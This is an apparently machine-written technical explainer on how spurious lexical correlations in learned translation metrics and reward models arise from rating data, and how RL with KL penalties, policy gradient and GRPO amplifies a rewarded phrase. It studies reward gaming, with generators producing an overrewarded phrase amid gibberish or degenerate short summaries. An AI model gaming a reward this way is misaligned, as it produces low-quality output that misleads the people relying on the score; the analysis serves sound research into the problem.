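# Spurious lexical correlations in reward models, and how they make translation systems overuse a phrase

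## Background: training a translation system on learned scores

Developers of machine translation systems now often finish training with reinforcement learning. A second neural network scores the system's translations, and each training step makes high-scoring translations more likely. The scoring network has learned from human ratings, and it can pick up accidental patterns in those ratings along with the raters' real judgements. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical case in which every rated translation containing "united nations" happens to be good, possibly because of how somebody collected the texts. The scoring network may then give the phrase itself a high score, and the translation system that trains on those scores may end up producing "united nations" almost all the time, surrounded by gibberish.

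Pang et al. (ACL 2023) offer this case as an illustration, not an experimental finding. They observed the same kind of fault with other words, but they did not train a system that overused "united nations". The case is instructive because the raters make no mistakes. The rated translations are good, and "united nations" is the right phrase wherever the source text mentions the organisation.

### How a translation system writes

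A translation system is a model of $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a translation $y$ given a source text $x$. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and the probability of each token depends on the source and on the tokens already written:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The probability of a translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the tokens of a three-token translation have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole translation has probability 0.36. A model that writes text one token at a time is called a generator, or a policy in reinforcement learning.

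The usual first stage of training is maximum likelihood training, which adjusts the generator's weights to make human translations, known as references, more probable given their source texts. At each position, the generator predicts the next token from the reference's preceding tokens. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes the resulting mismatch between training and use, when the generator has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including any errors. Researchers also judge the finished system by the quality of its translations, whereas maximum likelihood training raises the probability of one particular wording and gives no credit to an equally good one. Training directly on a measure of quality seems like the obvious solution, if such a measure is available.

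### How people and programs judge translations

People judge translations in several ways. A rater can score each translation, say from 0 to 100 (a direct rating), or choose the better of two translations of the same source (a pairwise comparison). The most detailed scheme in wide use is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. Professional translators read the translation in the context of its document, highlight each span of text that contains an error, and give the span a category and a severity. The score is a weighted count of the errors (Google Translate Research Team, 2026, *TranslateGemma Technical Report*). The standard range is 0 (best) to 25 (worst).

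One sentence in the MQM data that Pang and colleagues used says that "advantageous" private enterprises entered the "revolutionary base area" of south Jiangxi. The annotator marked both quoted expressions as major errors and the place name as a minor one. Annotators marked only the five most serious errors in a translation if it had more than five, so a sixth error would be treated as correct text.

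Human ratings are noisy even when the raters have relevant training. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan Team (2026) asked ten professional annotators who had majored in English to score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English on a scale from 0 to 100. The ten scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of about 16 points.

They are also slow and expensive, so researchers turned to programs. BLEU, the oldest program still in common use, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, and chrF does much the same with character sequences. These programs aren't trained on ratings, so they can't have learned to reward a particular phrase. But they give lower scores to correct translations whose wording differs from the reference.

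A learned metric is a neural network trained to predict human judgements of translation quality. COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are well-known examples. COMET is a pretrained multilingual language model fine-tuned to predict the human rating from the source, the translation and a reference. Quality estimation is the harder variant, in which the network receives only the source and the translation.

*An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026) describes how CometKiwi, a quality estimation model related to COMET, scores a translation. An encoder turns the source and the translation into one vector each. The model concatenates the two vectors with their absolute difference and elementwise product, and a small regression network maps the result to a predicted score $\hat{y}$. Training minimises $(\hat{y} - y)^2$, where $y$ is the human rating. Any text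 feature that helps predict $y$ will lower this error, whether or not it makes a translation good.

More recently, researchers have also prompted general-purpose language models to grade translations, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The *Hy-MT3* report reproduces figures on how well each kind of score agrees with human judgement, taken from the 2026 evaluation campaign of WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. The last column averages two measures of agreement, one for individual segments and one for whole systems, over eight translation directions.

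| Score | What it compares | Fitted to human ratings? | Agreement, WMT 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU (BLEU on word pieces) | translation, reference | no | 0.725 |
| chrF | translation, reference | no | 0.746 |
| COMET22 | source, translation, reference | yes | 0.736 |
| COMETKiwi22 | source, translation | yes | 0.575 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | source, translation | no, prompted | 0.830 |

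The two COMET models date from 2022, and on current systems the one that uses references does no better than counting characters. Part of the reason may be that developers now train and select their systems with metrics of this family, which would make the metrics worse at telling those systems apart. The figures are not enough to confirm this or rule it out. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), who organised the previous year's campaign, gave a related warning in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. They said that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations, and that the human ranking would replace it.

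### From ratings to a reward

Pang and colleagues describe a three-step pipeline. Researchers first collect rating data, which consists of generated texts with human judgements attached. They then fit a reward model to this data. Finally, they train the generator by reinforcement learning. The generator samples translations of a source text, the reward model scores them, and an update to the generator's weights makes the high-scoring translations more probable.

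The third step generally uses source texts from a separate collection, and the current generator translates them. No human has rated these translations. The reward model's accuracy on the rating data indicates how well it scores similar texts, but the generator's output changes with every update and may stop resembling the rated texts.

The number that training tries to raise is the expected reward minus a charge for moving away from the starting model:

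$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,R(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_{\mathrm{MLE}}(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the generator being trained, $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $p_{\mathrm{MLE}}$ is the generator as it was at the end of maximum likelihood training. The difference between the two logarithms is positive when a translation has become more probable since then. Its average over the generator's samples is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty.

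The weight $\beta$ scales the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a translation has become ten times as probable as it was, the difference in log-probability is about 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.23 units of reward. A high $\beta$ keeps the generator close to its starting point, which limits both the damage from a faulty reward model and the benefit from a sound one.

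Pang and colleagues used 0.1 in a translation experiment, and Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used 0.01 in *Mending the Holes*. The two values are a poor guide to which team constrained its generator more, because the rewards have different scales. Pang and colleagues added up a score for every token, while Liu and colleagues used a reward that could range from −25 to 20 for a whole translation.

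Several algorithms can update the generator. Minimum risk training, which Shen and colleagues brought to neural translation in 2016, raises the expected metric score over a set of the generator's own candidate translations. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, samples several translations of one source, gives each the advantage $A_i = (r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r))/\mathrm{std}(r)$, where $r_i$ is its reward, and makes those with a positive advantage more probable. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) explain in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* that GRPO saves memory because it doesn't need the extra network that earlier methods used to estimate expected reward. Pang and colleagues argue that the choice of algorithm doesn't matter for reward gaming, because any algorithm that succeeds in finding high rewards will also find undeserved ones.

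### Metrics as reward models

Reports from 2025 and 2026 show that this pipeline is now common practice. After supervised training, Google trained TranslateGemma with an ensemble of metrics as reward models. The ensemble included MetricX, given an empty reference so that it worked as quality estimation, and an error-marking model that the team had fitted to MQM ratings from WMT 2020 to 2023. It also included chrF, a language model that rated naturalness, and a general-purpose reward model. For a system covering 1,600 languages, *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports a reward that weights chrF++ (a variant of chrF) and MetricX equally, with a KL penalty toward the supervised model. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues averaged CometKiwi with a measure of similarity in meaning between source and translation, so this stage needed no reference translations. *Translation with Thought* (2026) compares BLEU,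 COMET, CometKiwi and two mixtures of them as rewards for one system.

Other developers reward their systems using a language model that judges the translations. The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that scores accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness separately. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, also used a judge, and afterwards had to repair their system's performance in a few low-resource languages because the judge was weak in them. The "united nations" mechanism applies most directly to metrics fitted to a particular set of ratings. A prompted judge is not fitted to ratings in the same sense, but judges have other biases, including a bias toward long answers that Gehrmann lists among the known problems.

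Gehrmann argues that evaluation metrics and reward models are much the same. Both take a generated text and return a score that should agree with human judgement, and both are prone to spurious correlations, meaning features that accompany good ratings without causing them. BLEURT has been used as both. Its developers introduced it as a metric in 2020, the WMT metrics competition tested it that year, and by 2021 other researchers were trying it as a reward model. In the other direction, *RIVAL* (2025) cites ReMedy, a system that treats translation evaluation as a reward-modelling problem and learns from pairwise preferences. Yet by Gehrmann's count, fewer than 10% of citations were between the two fields.

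He supports the argument with a small test on the hard part of a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the translation that humans rated higher. He compared CometKiwi, which was then three years old and had only 550 million parameters, with the two best language models from the benchmark's own study. CometKiwi scored 86% on English to Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o, and came within a point of the best model on English to German. It did badly into English, with 59% against 77% on Chinese to English. The results support the claim that a metric can do a reward model's job, and do it well in some translation directions, but they do not show that the older metric is the better choice overall.

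Gehrmann does distinguish a metric, which usually measures a narrow aspect of quality by a public definition, from a general reward model, which has to cover many tasks and reflects the policies of the company that built it. He also warns against using the same scorer for training and evaluation, since a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Learned metrics were still an improvement over word overlap. When researchers rewarded overlap, generators learned to produce the relevant words without fluent sentences around them, and by Gehrmann's account metrics that compare meaning reduced this problem considerably.

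### Lexical shortcuts and reward gaming

A lexical shortcut is a word or phrase that a reward model scores highly because it appeared in highly rated texts, even though it does not make a text good. Such a shortcut may do little harm if people only use the model to compare finished systems. Nothing in those systems' training favoured the phrase, so the undeserved points are likely to be few and scattered.

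Pang and colleagues use "reward gaming" for training in which the generator converges to high rewards while its outputs show undesirable patterns and are of low quality. In their hypothetical case, the generator games the reward by drifting toward writing "united nations" everywhere, because the phrase's high score gives it a shortcut. They avoid the more common term "reward hacking" because it also covers reward tampering, in which an agent alters the reward itself, for instance by running code that changes it. Liu and colleagues and Gehrmann use "reward hacking" in their work on text generation to mean what Pang and colleagues call gaming.

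## How rating data tie a phrase to a high score, and why accuracy tests miss it

A lexical shortcut can come from the choice of texts to rate, the raters themselves, their mistakes, or the format they had to use to record their judgements.

### Which texts people rated

In the "united nations" case, the problem comes from which translations the raters saw. Real rating data are narrow enough that this could happen in practice. The MQM data that Pang and colleagues used take their Chinese source texts from the 2020 and 2021 WMT news test sets and from TED talks, and their translations from systems entered in the WMT competitions, plus some human references. A phrase that occurs mainly in one kind of document, or mainly in one system's output, will be associated with the average rating of that document type or system. If a strong system had translated all the diplomatic news, for example, diplomatic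 vocabulary would look like a sign of quality.

*Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that metrics trained mostly on machine translations often give human translations lower scores, because human wording is more varied.

By chance, some phrases appear only in good translations. Suppose that 40% of the rated translations are good and that a phrase occurs in five of the rated translations. If the ratings are independent, all five will be good with probability $0.4^5$, or about 1%. A large collection contains thousands of phrases this rare, and out of 10,000 of them about 100 would appear only in good translations.

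There is evidence of such patterns in real data. In *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020) examined datasets commonly used to train quality estimation models. According to *Pushing the Right Buttons* (2021), they found that some tokens in a sentence were associated with high scores and others with low ones, and that the best models of the time had learned these associations.

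### Who rated them

Detailed ratings come from very few people. For the 2022 WMT campaign, Google employed seven professional translators for English to German and four for Chinese to English, according to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023). Two or three of them annotated each segment. If the four Chinese to English translators shared the work evenly, each rated between half and three quarters of the segments, so one person's dislike of a word can affect the scores.

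In the same work, pairwise agreement between MQM raters was about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English. This is higher than under simpler rating schemes, but it leaves plenty of room for personal preference.

Pang and colleagues focus on language varieties. Raters may favour one variety over another although neither is better. A German rater might mark down "Jänner", the normal Austrian word for January, and a reward model would then learn to prefer "Januar" even in translations for Austrian readers. The rater's judgement would not be a slip, and another rater with the same background would probably agree with it.

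Training and working conditions matter as well. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compares crowd workers' ratings of WMT systems with MQM ratings by professional translators. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently and clearly preferred human translations to machine output. A reward model fitted to the crowd's ratings would therefore have learned a different idea of good wording from much the same texts. (Raters' taste for particular words is also a suspect in the case of chat assistants that overuse them.)

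### Mistakes and labelling rules

Raters' random mistakes do limited harm because they fall on all sorts of phrases and partly cancel out, but mistakes that always go the same way do not. Pang and colleagues imagine annotators who judge negotiation texts and carelessly label every long paragraph as effective, so the reward model gives high scores to long nonsense. They also mention raters mislabeling a whole group of sentences on rare topics.

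In translation, the second kind could come from gaps in specialist knowledge. Raters who don't sail might reject "sheet" as a translation of the German *Schot*, the rope that controls a sail, and approve "sail rope" every time. The correct term would then get a low score and the wrong one a high score.

Having raters review existing annotations can help with some of this. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) describes such a study on news translations from the 2023 WMT data. Each segment had three human annotations and two automatic ones, and one of the segment's three original raters revised each annotation. Raters can catch what they overlooked this way, but the review seems less likely to change a judgement that all three sincerely share.

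The form of the labels can also mislead a reward model, even when every rater does the job properly. For example, MQM rules tell annotators to mark only the five most severe errors. The guidelines reproduced in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) also tell them to mark only the worst error where several fall on the same stretch of text. A reward model may then learn to accept the unmarked errors, but this is an inference from the rules. Pang and colleagues mention the five-error limit but do not measure its effect on their reward model.

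If the inference is right, annotators leave out the least severe errors, so they would falsely label small faults in articles, prepositions and punctuation as "no error" more often than mistranslated nouns.

The limit also affects whole-segment scores. A major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, so five major errors already reach the worst score, 25. Further errors don't change the score, so inserting a phrase into a translation that is already this bad would not worsen its rating.

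One rule, however, can give the phrase a bad label. When a translation is too garbled for the annotator to separate its errors, the annotator marks the entire segment as a single "non-translation" error, including any correct words. An annotator who saw "united nations" in the middle of gibberish would presumably apply this rule. The reward model can only learn from such a case if the rating data contain one.

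Annotation formats also change over time. WMT (2026) planned to collect that year's human annotations with a contrastive version of Error Span Annotation, a scheme in which raters mark errors and then score the whole translation. A metric trained on several years of WMT data may learn from labels produced under different rules.

### Gaps in the rating data

In each of these cases, raters judged texts containing the phrase, and their ratings lead the reward model to score it wrongly. Under covariate shift, by contrast, the generator produces a kind of text with few or no ratings, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Its score may be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the rating data.

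Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether a summary was faithful to an article, using data in which the shortest summary was seven tokens long. When they used the classifier as a reward, more than 90% of the generator's summaries had at most two tokens, although no rater had ever approved a summary that short. The ratings used to train BLEURT have a similar gap, since only 58 of the 247,157 translations were highly repetitive (more than 40% of their three-token sequences were repeats).

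Counting how often a phrase appears in good and bad translations can reveal a suspicious association, but this check can't be done for a type of text that is missing from the data. As the title of *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) indicates, fitting a metric to human ratings does not prepare it for every subject area.

The two faults can also occur in the same sentence. Raters have seen "united nations" many times, but only in good translations. The training data therefore contain no ratings of the phrase surrounded by gibberish, and the reward model's score for such a sentence depends on how far the model generalises from the phrase.

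### Sixty translations out of 10,000

A rare phrase can strongly affect a classifier. In an invented example, raters judge 10,000 translations and rate 4,000 of them (40%) good. Sixty of the translations contain "united nations". A strong system translated all sixty from formal texts, and the raters judged them all good.

Suppose that a simple classifier adds up evidence from several features:

$$P(\text{good}) = \sigma\big(b + w\,u(y) + \text{other features}\big)$$

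Here $u(y)$ is 1 if the translation contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't, $w$ is the classifier's weight for the phrase, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the sum into a probability.

At the start of training, $w$ is zero and the classifier gives every translation a 40% chance of being good. For each of the sixty translations, this is too low by 0.6. Training corrects the error partly by raising $w$, and the sixty corrections add up to an upward push of $60 \times 0.6 = 36$. The data contain no bad translations with the phrase, which would push $w$ down.

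If the classifier had already given these translations a 95% probability of being good, based on other features, the total push would still be upward but only $60 \times 0.05 = 3$. The phrase therefore gets the most credit when the other features don't capture what makes the translations good.

Because every translation with the phrase was rated good, $w$ would grow without limit if nothing restrained it. A common precaution is to add one imaginary good translation and one imaginary bad one to each group. With the phrase as the only feature, the estimated chance of being good is then 61/62, or 98.4%, for translations with the phrase and 39.6% for the rest, which gives a weight of about 4.5. If the weight stays the same in a classifier that would otherwise give a piece of gibberish a 1% chance of being good, adding "united nations" to the gibberish raises that chance to about 48%.

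A neural reward model might learn to disregard the phrase in gibberish, since it does more than add up words, but no rating in this collection would train it to do so.

If the classifier is tested in the usual way, on 1,000 translations set aside at random from the same collection, about six will contain the phrase. A classifier without the shortcut that is right 80% of the time would get about 4.8 of those six right on average. With the shortcut, it gets all six right, which raises its overall accuracy from 80% to 80.12%.

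The phrase appears in only six test items, or 0.6% of the total, so accuracy would fall by only about half a point even if the shortcut gave the wrong answer on all six. A larger test set from the same source would not help, since the phrase would be just as rare and would still appear only in good translations. Pang and colleagues demonstrated this problem with Sudoku grids, where a reward model with 99.3% test accuracy led to a generator whose output was mostly invalid.

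Researchers nevertheless relied on this kind of test for a long time. *Pushing the Right Buttons* reported in 2021 that very few studies had examined quality estimation models beyond their correlation with human judgements on held-out data.

### Observing a phrase and inserting it

The classifier in the example has learned something true: translations with "united nations" in this collection are good. The mistake is to treat this as the effect of the phrase. Causal inference has a notation for the difference, in which $do(\cdot)$ marks a change that somebody makes:

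$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{phrase}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{good} \mid do(\text{insert phrase})) \approx 0$$

We can find the second quantity by inserting the phrase into all 9,940 translations that lack it. If none of their sources mentions the organisation, this adds a serious error to the 3,940 good translations and does not improve the 6,000 bad ones. The phrase is associated with good ratings because formal sources and a strong system produced both, and inserting the phrase changes neither the source nor the system.

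An association between a phrase and high ratings is enough for some purposes. A company deciding which translations an editor should check first can use any feature that predicts quality, as long as new translations come from the same systems and the same kinds of text. But training a generator on the score changes how often the phrase appears, so the score must reflect how the phrase itself affects translation quality.

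Many lexical cues meet this requirement. If a German source contains "Vereinte Nationen" and two English translations differ only in that one has "united nations" and the other "united countries", the first deserves the higher score. An untranslated word or a missing "not" is also good evidence of an error. A cue is legitimate if changing only that word, with the same source, would change the quality of the translation. The MQM guidelines apply the same principle by having raters mark wording as wrong if it would be acceptable elsewhere but not in the document being translated.

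Under the correct rule, "united nations" is right when the source mentions the organisation, whereas the shortcut depends only on the translation. Both rules give the same answer in all sixty examples, so the ratings provide no evidence for one over the other.

### Text length as a test case

Researchers have studied text length more thoroughly than any single phrase, and it shows what evidence each kind of comparison can provide.

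Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, compared nine machine translations of each of 6,028 English Wikipedia segments with a French version that human editors had corrected. Longer source segments tended to get lower COMET scores, with rank correlations between −0.26 and −0.33 depending on the system. Length had almost no correlation with TER, the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the human version, divided by the human version's length.

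They hypothesize that COMET may have learned to associate source length itself with low quality, because a long source gives a translation system more opportunities for error and human raters give such translations lower scores. They did not test this by altering the length of any source. COMET could instead be predicting human scores correctly, since TER divides by length, whereas a human rater who scores a whole segment may reasonably mark it lower for three errors than for one.

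Zhang and colleagues varied length by taking professionally edited translations, which they treated as free of errors, and joining consecutive segments from the same document into passages of one to five segments. Although each step added only correct text, the average score from MetricX-24 QE (the reference-free version of the metric) fell by between 4 and 8 points out of 100, depending on the language, when a passage grew from one segment to five. CometKiwi's score fell by between 1.5 and 5.6 points. On this scale, a minor error lowers the score by 4 points.

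When a scorer can't judge every word with certainty, giving longer texts lower scores can be partly justified, because longer texts are likely to contain more errors. Zhang and colleagues considered this explanation and judged the drops too large for it, but they based this mainly on prompted language models, whose scores fell by up to 13.5 points. The explanation is more plausible for MetricX, whose scores fell less.

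The training data provide stronger evidence. Perfect translations were less common in longer texts, and MetricX's scores followed the same pattern. The team then trained a version to predict errors relative to length instead of total errors. Its scores depended less on length in passages of more than three segments. The two versions came within 1.5 points of each other on the standard tests of agreement with human ratings, so those results gave little sign that one had a stronger length bias.

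In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues held the content fixed and changed only the wording. They kept 1,759 pairs of translations, one longer than the other, that two professional raters had judged equal in quality. MetricX scored the shorter translation higher in 56.4% of pairs out of English and 51.9% into English, where an unbiased metric would do so in 50%. This effect is much weaker than the one for added content, so "length bias" covers at least two effects, and the result of an intervention depends on exactly what the experimenter changes. Larger versions of MetricX did not show a smaller bias, which makes sense if the bias comes from data they all share.

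For a generator, source length is probably a less dangerous cue than a word in the translation. All candidate translations of one source have the same source length, so if a reward model subtracts a fixed amount for a long source, GRPO removes that amount when it compares each candidate with the group's average. A word can appear in some candidates and not others, so its undeserved points remain after the comparison.

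### Scores that lose touch with the source

A reward model can learn to neglect the source even when it receives it as input. In ordinary rating data, each translation is paired with the text it was translated from. When "united nations" appears in the translation, its counterpart usually appears in the source, so checking for it adds little information. Comparing meaning across two languages is also hard, and if the wording of the translation alone predicts most ratings, learning to make that comparison reduces the model's error only slightly.

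Sun and colleagues found that quality estimation models could perform well with only the source or only the translation, and they regarded this as an artefact of the datasets. *PreQuEL* (2022) partly defends the source-only result, because some sentences are harder to translate than others, so the source does contain real information about how well a system will do. It agrees that a quality estimation model should not ignore part of its input, and it proposes including translations of unrelated sentences so that the model has to use the source. The defence does not extend to the translation-only result, because a model cannot determine whether "united nations" belongs in a translation without seeing the source.

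In *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics*, Cettolo, Gaido and colleagues (2025) tested how much two metrics, COMET-22 and MetricX-24-Hybrid, depend on the source. They used the output of several speech translation systems on MuST-C (TED talks, 33,295 segments) and Europarl-ST (parliamentary speeches, 88,227 segments). Each metric scored every translation twice with the same reference, first with the correct source transcript and then with the source from a different, randomly chosen segment. Cettolo and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, and also tried versions of the metrics that use no source.

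| Metric and source | MuST-C | Europarl-ST |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, shuffled source | 0.984 | 0.982 |
| COMET version without source | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| MetricX, shuffled source | 0.584 | 0.508 |
| MetricX version without source | 0.941 | 0.915 |

*Average correlation of each set of scores with the same metric's scores for the correct source.*

The pattern of COMET's scores hardly changed when the source was wrong. Cettolo and colleagues suggest that training led COMET to give the source far less weight than the reference. MetricX's scores changed a lot when the source was wrong, but its version without a source gave scores close to the normal ones. MetricX seems to detect a mismatch, while the reference supplies most of the information needed to tell good translations from bad ones.

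These correlations compare two sets of scores from the same metric, so they do not show how well either set agrees with human judgement. A correlation could also be high even if every score had dropped by the same amount, because a uniform shift does not change a Pearson correlation.

Most importantly, both metrics had a reference in the shuffled-source test. A reference is a correct translation of the source and contains nearly all of its meaning, so COMET could still penalise a stray "united nations" because the phrase was missing from the reference. Relying on the reference is sensible for a metric that always receives one. A quality estimation model has only the source to check against, and the COMET figure doesn't show whether such a model would detect that the source had changed.

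## How reinforcement learning multiplies a rewarded phrase

When a reward model gives a phrase undeserved points because of a lexical shortcut, training makes the generator more likely to write that phrase, and even a small bonus can make it far more likely. If training reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, a short formula gives the size of the increase. Real training usually stops earlier, so the increase also depends on how quickly the phrase spreads during training.

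### The optimum under a KL penalty

For one source text $x$, the objective is a sum over all possible translations:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the generator that maximises it:

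$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Their appendix derives the result for $\beta = 1$ and negative rewards, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a shorter proof for any $\beta$. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ gives $R = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

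$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the generator. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best choice.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence that updates it. On this reading, a generator can turn out badly because $\pi^*$ is a bad target or because training fails to reach a good one. A lexical shortcut makes the target bad, so a better training algorithm would only bring the generator closer to a bad target.

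Without a penalty, the best generator puts all its probability on the highest-scoring translation, or spreads it among several that tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and it happens even with a perfect reward. If a faulty reward favors a phrase, even a tiny bonus makes the best generator use the phrase every time, as long as the bonus lifts some translation containing it above all the others.

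### From a bonus to a multiplication of the odds

Suppose that the reward is the sum of two parts: a score that has nothing to do with the phrase, and a bonus $\delta$ if the translation contains it. Take two translations of the same source with equal first parts, $y^+$ with the phrase and $y^-$ without it. The constant $Z$ cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

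If translations with and without the phrase score equally well in all other respects, the same factor applies to the phrase as a whole. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the starting model uses the phrase and $p^*$ the probability at the optimum. Then

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

Suppose the phrase appears in 0.1% of the starting model's translations (odds of 1 to 999) and $\beta$ is 0.1. A bonus of 0.5 multiplies the odds by $e^5$, about 148, so the phrase ends up in about 13% of translations. Doubling the bonus squares this factor, so a bonus of 1 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and raises the share to about 96%. The phrase reaches half of all translations at a bonus of about 0.69.

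| Share at the start | Bonus 0.1 | Bonus 0.5 | Bonus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.15% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 13% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |

*Share of translations with the phrase at the optimum, for β = 0.1. These are calculations from the formula, not measurements.*

Only the ratio $\delta/\beta$ matters, so a bonus of 0.5 with $\beta = 0.05$ has the same effect as a bonus of 1 with $\beta = 0.1$.

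The calculation assumes that the bonus is the same wherever the phrase appears, that the generator is flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$, and that training reaches it. If forcing the phrase into a sentence loses points elsewhere, for example because the reward model penalizes the broken grammar around it, only the difference counts. A bonus of 1 with a loss of 0.5 gives 13% instead of 96%.

The formula holds for one source text at a time, so the starting share must be the phrase's probability for that text. "United nations" might appear in 0.1% of a system's translations because 0.1% of the sources mention the organisation and the system translates the name correctly each time. The phrase then has a starting probability near 100% for those sources and a tiny one for all the others. Suppose it is one in a billion for a text about football. With $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 1 raises it to about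 0.002%, which is still too rare to notice, but a bonus of 2 raises it to about 33%. A word or punctuation mark that could plausibly appear in almost any sentence starts with a much higher probability in each one, so it needs a much smaller bonus to spread.

### Slow growth, then fast growth

The formula gives only the end point. The simplest way to reach it is policy gradient, which Pang and colleagues used. Each update raises the log-probability of a sampled text in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward over the previous 50 updates. A text that scores below the baseline becomes less probable.

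Consider a generator with a single choice, to write the phrase or not, and a single weight $\theta$ that sets the probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the function that turned sums into probabilities in the classifier example. The expected reward is a constant plus $\delta p$, and its slope is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \delta\, p\,(1-p)$$

The expected update to $\theta$ is about $0.001\,\delta$ at $p = 0.1\%$ and $0.25\,\delta$ at $p = 50\%$, which is 250 times as large. A given change in $\theta$ also moves $p$ less when $p$ is near zero, so $p$ grows at a rate proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$.

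If the steps are small and there is no KL penalty, we can integrate this growth rate. On the way from 0.1% to 50%, the phrase spends 89% of the training time getting to the first 1%. The next stretch, from 50% to 90%, takes about 1% as long as everything before it. A smaller bonus makes the whole process slower in proportion, but the shape of the curve stays the same. A developer who checks the outputs early may therefore find nothing wrong. (Pang and colleagues plotted such curves for real generators.)

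The slope is an average over many samples, but in any one update the generator can learn only from texts it has written. If a phrase appears in 0.1% of outputs, a batch of 1,024 translations has a 64% chance of containing it. If the phrase appears in one output in a million, the chance is about 0.1%, and most training runs would end before the phrase had been rewarded more than a few times. A phrase that the generator never samples gets no direct reinforcement, however highly the reward model would score it. Its probability can still drift, because all phrases share the network's weights and because making one output less probable must make another more probable.

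Many current algorithms also clip the update, so that once a text's probability has risen by a set fraction since the batch was sampled, the objective stops rewarding further increases. Liu and colleagues set this fraction at 20%. Clipping slows the spread of a phrase but doesn't stop it, because the next batch starts from the new probability. If a phrase's share of outputs grew by exactly 20% per batch, it would rise from 0.1% to more than half in 35 batches.

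### Dividing by the spread of the group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for training a language model on mathematics problems, with 64 sampled answers to each question. Liu and colleagues use eight translations per source. Dividing each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation puts all sources on a common scale, so that a source with widely spread rewards does not dominate training. It also magnifies the effect of a small bonus when the rewards in a group are otherwise close together.

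Suppose that eight translations of one source would all get the same reward, but one contains the phrase and gets $\delta$ more. The mean rises by $\delta/8$, so the translation with the phrase is $7\delta/8$ above it. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,\delta/8$. The advantage is therefore

$$A = \frac{7\delta/8}{\sqrt{7}\,\delta/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$$

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the bonus, so a translation that scores 0.01 above seven tied samples gets the same advantage as one that scores 10 above them. Without the division, a bonus of 0.01 would give an advantage of only 0.00875. With the division and a group of 64 samples instead of eight, the one translation with the bonus would have an advantage of $\sqrt{63}$, about 7.9.

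Li, Jiang and colleagues prove the same result for a system that recommends films and books (*Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, 2026). They rewarded the system for naming titles that people had suggested on Reddit. If the reward is the share of people replying who named a title, a title named by one person out of 40 can get the same advantage as one named by all 40. For a group of eight, they calculate an advantage of 2.47 instead of 2.65 because they use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight.

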